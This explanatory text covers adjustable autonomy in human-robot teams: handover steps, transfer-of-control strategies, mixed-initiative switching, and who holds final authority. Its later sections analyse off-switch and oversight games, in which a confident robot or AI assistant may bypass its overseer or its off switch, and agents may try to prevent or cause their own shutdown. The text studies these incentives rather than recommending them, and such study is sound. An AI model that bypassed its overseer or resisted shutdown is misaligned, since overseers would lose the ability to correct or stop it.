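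They therefore let the robots bid for the operator's help. Before each step, every robot estimates how much better it would do with help than without it, and the highest positive bid wins. All the robots then learn from how well the operator did. Success at one robot's task may show that the operator could help with a more valuable task elsewhere, so the researchers add a bonus to a bid when helping that robot would reveal more about the operator's skill. With two robots, the bidding system did about as well as the joint plan when the bonus had a moderate weight. The robots learned too little about the operator when the weight was too low, and learning took up too much of the operator's time when it was too high.

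The researchers also tested four robots navigating a simulated city, where the operator had to free any robot that got stuck. The average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with an earlier method that treats the operator's performance as known in advance. Each robot had two minutes to prepare a bid, which is far too long for a robot in the middle of a crosswalk, but the researchers report that bidding still did better with much less computing time. Their model also keeps the operator's skill constant during a mission, so it leaves out the fatigue that was central to the drone example.

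## Handing over control

The planners in the previous section choose who should control each step, but choosing the operator helps little if they cannot take control in time. They may be away from the desk, busy with another robot, or looking at the screen without knowing what the robot was trying to do. As Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a person who takes over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it. This can take longer than doing the task by hand from the start, especially if reliable automation has left the person out of practice.

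### The steps of a handover

Suppose that a delivery robot detects roadworks ahead that it cannot pass alone. A complete handover to a remote operator has six steps:

1. The robot requests help, and explains what the problem is and how long the operator has.
2. It waits for a response, perhaps slowing down to gain time.
3. It checks that the operator is ready. Pressing a button shows that someone is there, but a question about the obstacle, or a first small steering correction, is better evidence that they understand the situation.
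4. It transfers the controls at an agreed moment.
5. Both sides confirm who is in control. Otherwise each may believe that the other is driving.
6. If nobody responds in time, the robot starts its fallback, such as stopping at the side of the path.

A robot must request a handover early enough to carry out its fallback if the operator doesn't take over. If a robot approaching roadworks needs 10 seconds to stop safely and the operator needs 30 seconds to take over, it has to make the request at least 40 seconds before it reaches them. If 30 seconds is only the average, many handovers will still fail, so the designer should plan for a slow operator. The robot also has to make its request while a safe fallback is still available, so it can't wait until it is in the middle of a crosswalk.

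Nylin and colleagues give an example from air traffic control in which two aircraft at the same altitude are on conflicting paths. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would take it too close to a neighbouring sector, and the automation isn't authorised to ask that sector's controller for permission. A left turn is also possible but would make the flight longer. The automation therefore consults its own controller, who must answer before the aircraft reaches the last point at which the right turn would work. In their design, the automation monitors how busy the controller is and times its request accordingly, but it always presents the same kind of information so that the controller knows what to expect. The system is imaginary and the single scenario was scripted, so the example illustrates the design but doesn't test it.

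### Planning for silence

A simple timeout covers the case in which nobody answers, but it can force the system to make a decision it is bad at. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe how this happened in their own research group. Each member had a software assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. At first, when Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set it to act alone after five minutes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

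Their solution was to plan a whole sequence of transfers, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, $H(5)A$ means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides alone. A strategy can also include an action $\mathcal{D}$ that gains time by changing the arrangements with other people, such as postponing the meeting. $H\mathcal{D}HA$ therefore means that the agent asks the human, gains time, keeps waiting for the human, and then decides alone.

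The value of a strategy depends on the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer at each moment, and the cost of waiting. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, $w(t)$ the total cost of waiting until time $t$, and $f(t)$ the probability density of an answer at time $t$. If the agent takes the decision back at time $T$, the expected value is

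$$\int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H-w(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_A-w(T)]\int_T^{\infty} f(t)\,dt .$$

The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest. The agent should keep waiting as long as the chance of an answer in the next moment, multiplied by the advantage of the human's decision, exceeds the loss from waiting for that moment.

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a hot meal and has stopped at a crosswalk. Its expected loss is 15 if it decides alone and 3 if the operator decides. Asking adds 2 to the loss because it interrupts the operator, who has a 30 per cent chance of answering in each minute if they have not answered yet. The first minute of waiting adds 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, as the customer grows impatient. Each minute also has a 30 per cent chance of reducing the loss by 12, which is an expected reduction of 3.6. The robot should therefore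 wait at most three minutes, because a fourth would add 4.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 15.0 |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 16.1 |
| Ask, wait up to three minutes, then decide alone | 13.0 |
| The same, but warn the customer after three minutes and wait up to three more | 12.3 |

The last row assumes that a message to the customer costs 2 and resets the cost of the next minute to 1. If the message cost more than about 4, the robot would do better to decide alone after the first three minutes. A second message would probably annoy the customer more than the first, which the Friday with 50 delays did not account for.

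If every minute of waiting did the same harm and the chance of an answer never changed, an agent that had good reason to ask would have good reason to wait forever, because its comparison between waiting and deciding would give the same result each minute. But a long silence suggests that the operator isn't there, so the estimated chance of an answer should fall and the agent should take the decision back sooner. Scerri and colleagues show that extra time is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because an absent operator won't use it and one who answers promptly won't need it.

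No single strategy suited all of Friday's decisions. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model's values were 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking first and then deciding alone, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, like the planners in the previous section, to choose each action based on the user's location and the time left. They also ruled out delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

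From June to December 2000, the new version monitored nearly 700 meetings and repeated none of the earlier serious mistakes. Systems of this kind are rarely used for so long, but the users belonged to the research group that built it, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

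The researchers found that for choosing a presenter, where conditions hardly varied from one meeting to the next, three lines of code that asked first and then decided alone gave nearly the same results as a full planner. In simulations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. Simple strategies were usually best when the harm from waiting grew very slowly or very fast.

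### Routes that depend on a handover

The risk of a failed handover can also affect earlier choices, such as the route. In 2016, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein proposed a hierarchical planning model for semi-autonomous cars. The lower level manages a single transfer of control, during which the car can only infer the driver's condition. The upper level plans the route and whether the car or the driver should handle each stretch.

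Suppose one route is ten minutes faster but includes a stretch that only the driver can handle. If the driver fails to take over, the car has to stop safely at the roadside and loses an hour. With an alert driver who fails one time in 20, the expected delay is three minutes, so the faster route is still better. With a drowsy driver who fails one time in four, the expected delay is 15 minutes, so the car should take the slower route. A planner that assumed every handover would succeed would choose the faster route in both cases.

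### When either side can take control

In a mixed-initiative arrangement, the system can transfer control without asking the operator, which is useful if the operator is too busy to notice that the robot has stopped. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a switcher that compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed expected by an "expert", a route planner that assumes the map is complete and the sensors are perfect. The error $e_t$ is the expected speed minus the actual speed.

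A brief pause should not trigger a switch, so the switcher smooths the error:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}.$$

The researchers first used a threshold of 0.07 metres per second, fitted to when people chose to switch in an earlier experiment. If the robot stops and the error jumps from zero to its maximum of 0.1, the smoothed error passes this threshold on the 20th update. Control then switches from the operator to the automated system, or back. In a pilot experiment, this version switched far too often. The researchers replaced it with a fuzzy-logic version, which uses overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large" error instead of a single cut-off. It also does not switch control while the robot is reversing, since whoever is driving may be trying to get out of a corner.

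Two experiments tested the new version. In the first, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze. Artificial sensor noise disrupted the robot's own navigation in one area, and in another the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around a university building to look for hazard signs and "victims", which were stuffed animals.

| Who could switch | Mean time, simulated robot | Mean time, real robot |
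|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the operator drove throughout | not compared | 366.3 s |
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 327.9 s |
| Operator or system | 374.2 s | 349.5 s |
| System only | 392.3 s | not tested |

The mixed-initiative arrangement was significantly faster than operator-only switching in the simulation, and people reported less workload. But the operator-only results came from the same people seven months earlier, so they had already practised on the maze before trying the new arrangement. Practice could therefore explain much of the gain, especially since the system made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run.

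The second experiment varied the order of the arrangements to balance out the effects of practice, and the advantage disappeared. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than driving by hand the whole time, while the mixed-initiative arrangement did not differ significantly from either. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred around a box that was not on the map. The switcher measured this as a lack of progress towards the original goal and gave control to the robot, and the operator took it back.

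The number of switches fits this explanation. Runs had about 15 switches in the mixed-initiative arrangement and nine when only the operator could switch. The system made 3.4 of the 15. If operators had reversed all of these, the system's switches and the reversals would together have added nearly seven, close to the actual difference of six. Runs in which the system switched more often also took longer, but this is weaker evidence, because the system may have switched more often for operators who were struggling.

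### Sensing whether the operator is available

When a robot is stationary, its operator may be busy elsewhere or studying something on the camera. The robot's speed is the same in both cases, so a switcher needs information about the operator to tell them apart. Chiou and colleagues suggest this as future work. Petousakis and colleagues, including Chiou, followed up in 2020 with a mixed-initiative controller that uses an ordinary webcam and computer vision to infer whether the operator is available.

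A camera can help detect an absent or distracted operator, but someone facing the screen may still not understand what is on it. Operators may also look away to do their work, as in the second experiment, where they had to mark victims and hazards on a paper floor plan. Friday estimated how soon a user would answer from the user's location, which is a less direct sign of availability. Neither method replaces the readiness check in a handover.

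### Preventing rapid switching

Even when the robot and operator agree about the goal, a noisy estimate of the robot's chance of success can make control pass back and forth. Suppose the robot hands over control whenever the estimate is below 0.85 and takes it back whenever the estimate is above 0.85. If the estimate wavers between 0.83 and 0.87, control switches each time it crosses 0.85. Engineers usually prevent this by using a different threshold for each direction, which is known as hysteresis. If the robot hands over control below 0.80 and takes it back only above 0.90, the same wavering causes no switches.

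Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is a set time the system has to wait after each switch before it can switch again. A long dwell time gives the operator a chance to settle in but also delays necessary switches, so designers may want to exempt emergencies.

Neither remedy settles a disagreement about what the robot should be doing. The switcher in Chiou and colleagues' experiments had a dwell time of a couple of seconds, but it still came into conflict with operators. An operator who needs ten seconds to read a sign will still be reading when the dwell time ends. A longer dwell time would make conflicts less frequent, but the switcher would still be working towards the wrong goal. The researchers suggest predicting the operator's intentions, explaining each switch, and letting either the operator or the system refuse one, for example in the middle of a manoeuvre.

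### Blending commands instead of switching

The system can avoid abrupt switches by combining the operator's commands with its own. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}} .$$

Here $u$ is a command such as a velocity. The operator has full control when $\alpha$ is 0, and the system does when $\alpha$ is 1. In between, they share control in the strict sense described in the first section. The system can change $\alpha$ continuously, for example as it becomes more confident about what the operator wants.

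*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm that picks items out of a container. The system uses the operator's gaze and joystick movements to estimate the probability that each of six items is the target. It calculates the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and scales it to run from 0 to 1. If all six items are equally likely, the entropy is 1 and the arm follows the operator. If one item has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.02 each, the entropy is about 0.27, so the system's own plan gets a weight of 0.73. The weights go into a planner that also avoids obstacles, so the arm does not simply average two commands.

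The twenty people who tried the system took 4.4 seconds per item on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier methods that based the amount of help on the distance to the items. They did not feel significantly more or less in control than with the better of the two earlier methods. Genua and colleagues did not test the system without gaze tracking, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from gaze tracking.

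Blending works best when the operator and the system can both give continuous commands towards the same goal. It does not suit a yes-or-no decision such as approving a purchase. Simple averaging can also be dangerous when there are two good options. If the operator steers left around a post and the robot steers right, averaging their commands sends the robot into the post. Blending also needs an operator who is already at the controls, so it cannot replace a handover to someone who was doing something else.

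### Flip-Team: including the chance of an override

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) object that blending burdens the operator with constant input. Their framework, Flip-Team, gives control to one side at a time and lets the operator override the system. Its switching rule includes the override propensity $p$, the probability that the operator takes over when the system has not requested it.

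Let $\Delta$ be the expected future saving if the operator is in control instead of the system. Switching costs the operator $c_H$ in effort and attention, and a request costs the system $c_A$. While the system is in control, there are three options to compare:

| Option | Expected cost, compared with no change |
|---|---|
| The system keeps control | $0$ |
| The operator tries to override without a request | $c_H - p\Delta$ |
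| The operator takes over at the system's request | $c_H + c_A - \Delta$ |

Relying on an override is better than leaving the system in control if $\Delta$ is above $c_H/p$. It is better than an agreed handover if $\Delta$ is below $c_A/(1-p)$. Both can be true only if

$$p \ge \frac{c_H}{c_H + c_A}.$$

In the paper's example, $c_H$ is 0.3 and $c_A$ is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If the operator's propensity is 0.7, an override is best when the saving is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above that range. If the propensity is below 0.6, relying on an override is never best. The operator may still be the better controller, but the system should then ask for an agreed handover.

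When the operator is in control, the two sides agree to hand control to the system only if this would save more than $c_H + c_A$, or 0.5. Small advantages in either direction therefore don't cause a switch. This has the same effect as separate thresholds, except that the gap comes from the costs of switching instead of the designer's choice.

The theorem in the paper differs from this comparison when $p$ is low, because it prescribes an agreed handover once $\Delta$ exceeds $c_A/(1-p)$. With a propensity of 0.3, this threshold is about 0.29. If the saving were 0.4, the handover would cost 0.5 and leave the team 0.1 worse off than if the system had kept control.

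Finding $p$ is harder. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides the system when given the opportunity. But if the system rarely needs overriding, the count would be low even for an operator who would step in at once in an emergency. Banik and Hovakimyan presented an earlier version of the framework in *Flip Co-op* (2025), where they acknowledged that $p$ cannot be measured directly and may change with the situation. They suggested that $p$ reflects a mismatch between the operator's goals and the system's, and offered an alternative model that gives the operator and the system their own costs.

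The 2026 paper tests Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that has to descend to a target altitude. The simulated human corrects errors quickly but at a high cost, and the autonomous controller is slower and cheaper. These are the averages over 1,000 runs:

| Method | Total cost | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| System always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
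| Human in control whenever the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Flip-Team's cost is 6 per cent lower than with the human always in control and 11 per cent lower than with the system always in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match its results. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the single-threshold method's poor result to unnecessary switches. But that method switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches probably mattered more than their number.

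The researchers also gave Flip-Team the correct override propensity for every moment, information it would not have with a real operator. They set this at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. The whole flight lasts three seconds, which is too short for most people to notice a problem, understand it and take the controls.

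## Who has the final authority

When the switcher in Chiou and colleagues' experiments gave control to the robot, some operators took it back, and nothing in the design determined whose choice should stand. Final authority is the right to settle such a disagreement, and it is separate from control. During a supervised crossing the robot drives, but the operator has final authority if the robot must obey a command to stop. A designer who lets a meta level change the cooperation level must therefore decide whether the meta level may take control from an unwilling operator, and whether it may refuse to give control up.

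### The case for the human

Under the principle of human-centred automation, the operator must keep final authority, and only the operator may decide when to transfer control. Inagaki, who takes the principle from Billings and Woods, calls it reasonable but argues against applying it everywhere. He considers the ten-level scale compatible with the principle up to level 5, where the computer needs the operator's agreement to act. At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator objects in time.

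One reason to give the human final authority is that computers fail, through faulty hardware, software errors or wrong data. If the computer decides when to take over, the operator has to monitor it as well as do the original task. Another reason is responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) note in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that people usually hold the human responsible for safety and therefore put the human in command. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for instance, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. It would be hard to blame a driver for a manoeuvre they could not refuse.

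The operator may also know something that the machine's model leaves out, such as why the road ahead is closed. The machine cannot account for that fact, even if engineers make its computer more reliable or legislators move responsibility to the manufacturer.

Rouse argued in 1988 that the principle fails when people most need help, because somebody with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. Inagaki cites some supporting experiments. In one from 1993, people who grew tired while doing several tasks at once became less likely to switch on the automation when they should have. A 2001 simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 did best on mental workload, so level 5, which waits for the operator's agreement, was best on neither.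 But these measures do not show how often the plant would have ended up in a dangerous state.

### An engine failure during takeoff

Inagaki's main example is an engine that fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. If the aircraft is below a speed called V1, the pilots should abort the takeoff. Otherwise, they should continue, climb and make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

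Pilots have to interpret the usual message, "Engine failure", as meaning abort the takeoff below V1 and continue above it. The rule is simple, but they have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies aborting, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

Inagaki built a probability model that allows for false alerts, misunderstandings, hesitation and the different costs of wrong or late decisions. By comparing the expected losses after an alert, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout the takeoff:

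- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simpler calculation shows why the answer can change with speed. Suppose that 97 per cent of the pilot's timely decisions are right, that 92 per cent of the computer's decisions are right, and that every late decision is wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the pilot should have authority as long as more than about 95 per cent of the pilot's decisions come in time (0.92 divided by 0.97). Most pilots could probably manage that far below V1, but in the last second before V1 they might not, even though their judgement is better than the computer's.

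As an alternative, Inagaki suggested making the pilot's decision easier by displaying "Go" or "Abort" along with the engine message. He proved that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display supported the decision directly. But when he tested this with Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when the pilot and computer traded authority.

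Because the argument assumes the pilot is hesitating, it supports letting the computer decide only when the pilot has not yet decided. Overruling a pilot who has made up their mind needs a stronger justification.

### Late actions and wrong actions

Inagaki and Sheridan sort a car driver's possible actions into those that the situation needs, those that it allows but does not require, and those that are inappropriate. The computer has grounds to step in if it detects no sign of a needed action, such as braking when the car ahead slows suddenly, or if it detects an inappropriate one, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. It should leave allowable actions to the driver.

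For braking, they compare a warning with automatic emergency braking. Let $s$ be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, $d$ the probability that it notices the driver is not braking, and $r$ the probability that the driver responds to a warning. If the computer's two checks fail independently, then

$$P(\text{warning prevents the accident}) = s\,d\,r, \qquad P(\text{braking prevents the accident}) = s\,d .$$

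Automatic braking prevents more accidents than warnings do whenever some drivers ignore warnings or react too late. Both can produce false alarms. If the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one with probability $f$, it wrongly warns or brakes with probability $fd$.

These formulas do not include how often danger arises. Suppose that $s$ is 0.95, $d$ is 0.98, $r$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.01, and that one check in 1,000 involves a real danger and a driver who is not braking. In 100,000 checks, automatic braking would prevent 93 accidents out of 100, and warnings would prevent 74. Either system would also respond to a safe situation 979 times. Replacing warnings with braking would prevent about 19 more accidents, but it would cause more than 50 episodes of needless braking for each additional accident prevented. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that a car behind might run into one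 that brakes for no reason, but their formulas do not compare that harm with the accidents prevented. The formulas also leave out the possibility that automatic braking starts but fails to prevent the accident, as could happen on ice.

For the lane change, the computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a moment. Inagaki and Sheridan call the stiffer wheel soft protection because the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. They call ignoring the driver's steering hard protection. Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it does not depend on the driver giving up the manoeuvre. It also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it blocks a lane change that was safe and may have been necessary.

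The independence assumption is reasonable for braking, because a car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the pedal. It is weaker for lane changes, where the computer has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror. A driver who has no plan to change lanes may look in the mirror because a fast car is approaching. The computer would then wrongly infer that the driver is about to pull out, just when doing so would be dangerous. This error may do little harm, because drivers who are not turning the wheel will not feel the protection unless the car also sounds an alert.

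Drivers do not always want the safest arrangement. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings, automatic braking and hard protection in a driving simulator, with a computer that always assessed the traffic and the driver correctly. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented accidents that warnings did not. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They favour designs that let the human take authority back, such as soft protection.

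Resistance may also be sensible, because real computers can misjudge which actions a situation needs, as Chiou and colleagues' switcher did.

### The off-switch game

In the systems discussed so far, the designer decides how much authority the machine gets. But a machine that could block interference might also have an incentive to do so, or not to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies these incentives with a simple model. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how much the human would value a certain action. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

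Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide and the human always judges correctly, only a good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, more than acting at once or switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the action. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The argument resembles the one for the value of a computation, since the robot loses nothing by learning the human's decision, which could change what it does.

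People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability $h$, waiting is worth $6(1-h) - 8h$, or $6 - 14h$. This is better than switching off as long as $h$ is below about 43 per cent. The robot tolerates far less error once it is confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
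|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | $6 - 14h$ | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | $9.5 - 10.5h$ | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1h$ | 2% |

Confidence reduces a robot's incentive to defer to the human, even when that confidence is unjustified. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that an action is good, the true probability is 0.6, and the human errs 15 per cent of the time. The robot estimates that waiting is worth 7.9 and acting is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.9. Calibration therefore affects whether a system accepts correction as well as when it asks questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

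They do not think that a robot should always defer to a human. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their mathematical model assumes less serious human error than this example does, with most mistakes occurring when little is at stake.

Whether a robot should defer depends on the kind of mistakes its overseer makes as well as the number. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalises the calculation to allow separate error rates for good and bad actions. Suppose a strict overseer stops every bad action but also half of the good ones, while a lax one allows every good action but also half of the bad ones. When the robot's probability that its action is good is 0.6, waiting is worth 3 with the strict overseer and 2 with the lax one, so the robot should defer to either.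 At 0.95, acting is worth 8.5, while waiting is worth 4.75 with the strict overseer and 9 with the lax one, so the robot would bypass the strict overseer and defer to the lax one.

### When the reason to defer disappears

Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result holds only if waiting loses no value. In the example, a perfect human's decision adds 6 to the value of the robot's next-best option when the probability is 0.6, but only 1 when it is 0.95. Any delay or interruption that lost more than 1 in value would make the confident robot act alone.

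The human also has to know what the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a software assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is compatible with. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

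| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. This second arrangement is the best one, and it bypasses the user half the time even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what the user wants.

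If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could safely wait every time. This is a good reason to show operators what the system has observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial measures, such as giving the human more information or letting the two sides communicate a limited amount, sometimes make the assistant defer less.

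Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such sources as a further condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty in the system and human interventions rational enough to be informative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that did might not learn people's actual preferences.

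A robot may also have the wrong model of what people care about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the model lacks something that people care about, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, the delivery robot that counted cars but ignored visibility could mistake a sensible refusal in fog for an error. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient, which is usually the safer mistake.

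Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until robots' models of human preferences are better. They also propose a way to detect when a model is missing a feature. A robot that uses one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it would disobey that order, its model is probably incomplete.

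Some researchers look for a solution that does not depend on uncertainty about preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes looser design requirements, under which shutdown behaviour should differ with the circumstances and a system may encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

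### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game has a single decision and a human who always responds. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend it to long tasks and a human with limited attention. They leave an existing AI agent unchanged and add a layer on top. At each step, this layer chooses either to "play" (carry out the agent's proposed action) or to "ask", and at the same moment the human chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee".

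| System | Human | What happens | Reward if the proposed action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | Trusts | The proposed action goes ahead | −50 |
| Plays | Oversees | The proposed action still goes ahead | −50.1 |
| Asks | Trusts | The proposed action goes ahead | −50.1 |
| Asks | Oversees | The human's intervention can replace the action or shut the system down | −0.2 |

The rewards come from one of their experiments, in which the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. These rewards exclude later steps and a small penalty for each step, and are based on the assumption that the intervention finds a safe action.

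In Overman and Bayati's model, the human cannot override a system that "plays", or acts without asking. They chose this rule to represent settings in which forced intervention is too expensive or impossible. Monitoring the system has no effect unless it asks, so the system has the final authority over whether the human takes part.

The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy would still be safe for the human. The game must be a potential game, which means there is a single function, $\Phi$, such that whenever one player alone changes its policy, that player's value changes by the same amount as $\Phi$. The human's value is then $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the system's policy. The theorem also requires the ask-burden condition, which is that this term does not fall when the system plays instead of asking.

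Suppose the system switches from asking to playing at one step and gains 2. Then $\Phi$ also rises by 2. The human gains this 2 plus the change in the separate term, which cannot be negative. Therefore, a switch to more autonomy that benefits the system cannot harm the human.

The conclusion of this proof follows mostly from its conditions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give the system and the human identical rewards, and Overman and Bayati accept that the conclusion is then straightforward. If the rewards differ by private amounts of up to $\kappa$ per step, the human may lose as much as $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible loss is 200, four times the penalty for an unsafe action.

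The second theorem assumes identical rewards and at least one pair of policies that never leads to an unsafe action. In the safe pair with the lowest cost of oversight, neither player can reduce that cost alone without making an unsafe action possible. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not guarantee that two players who learn separately will find the safe pair. As the table shows, asking adds a cost without any benefit if the human always trusts, and so does overseeing if the system always plays. Playing and trusting when there is danger is therefore also stable, although the result is far worse.

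In the experiments, the players found safe policies. The first experiment used a 10-by-12 grid. After the agent had learned an efficient route to its goal, the researchers added lava that blocked the route in three places. The human could recognise danger but did not know the way, so an intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached its goal. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50 to 28 per cent of steps.

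When the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the system's penalty for asking, the system asked at about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw about 32 per cent, still without violations. However, the players learned from penalties for entering simulated lava, and nobody could train a real robot by letting it have accidents.

The second experiment used 144 tasks for software agents with access to tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one task, a user asks the agent to let in everyone invited to a party, but does not say when their access should end. The researchers trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on 114 of the tasks, one as the system and the other as the human, and tested them on the remaining 30.

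At risky steps, the system asked about 99 per cent of the time and the model in the human's role oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. The average reward in the tests rose from about −20 to 8.4. When training began, both models already chose the cautious action at about 85 per cent of risky steps and at 40 to 50 per cent of safe ones, so much of their learning consisted of asking and overseeing less at safe steps.

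Overman and Bayati acknowledge that no person took part. The tasks also ensured that asking and overseeing together prevented the violation, so the overseer never made a mistake. The figures come from ten training runs that Overman and Bayati call successful, and they do not show how often training fails. Even the remaining 1 per cent of risky steps is a concern in this design, because the human cannot stop a system that fails to ask.

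### Safeguards outside the system's judgement

A designer can add safeguards that do not depend on the system's incentive to defer. A hard limit, such as a ban in the autonomy profile on crossing a main road alone, removes an option. The limit holds even if the robot is overconfident, but the robot must still recognise a main road when it reaches one. The limit also applies on the rare occasion when crossing alone would be safest. Giving the human final authority in every case is another hard limit, and it can also do harm, as the engine failure shows.

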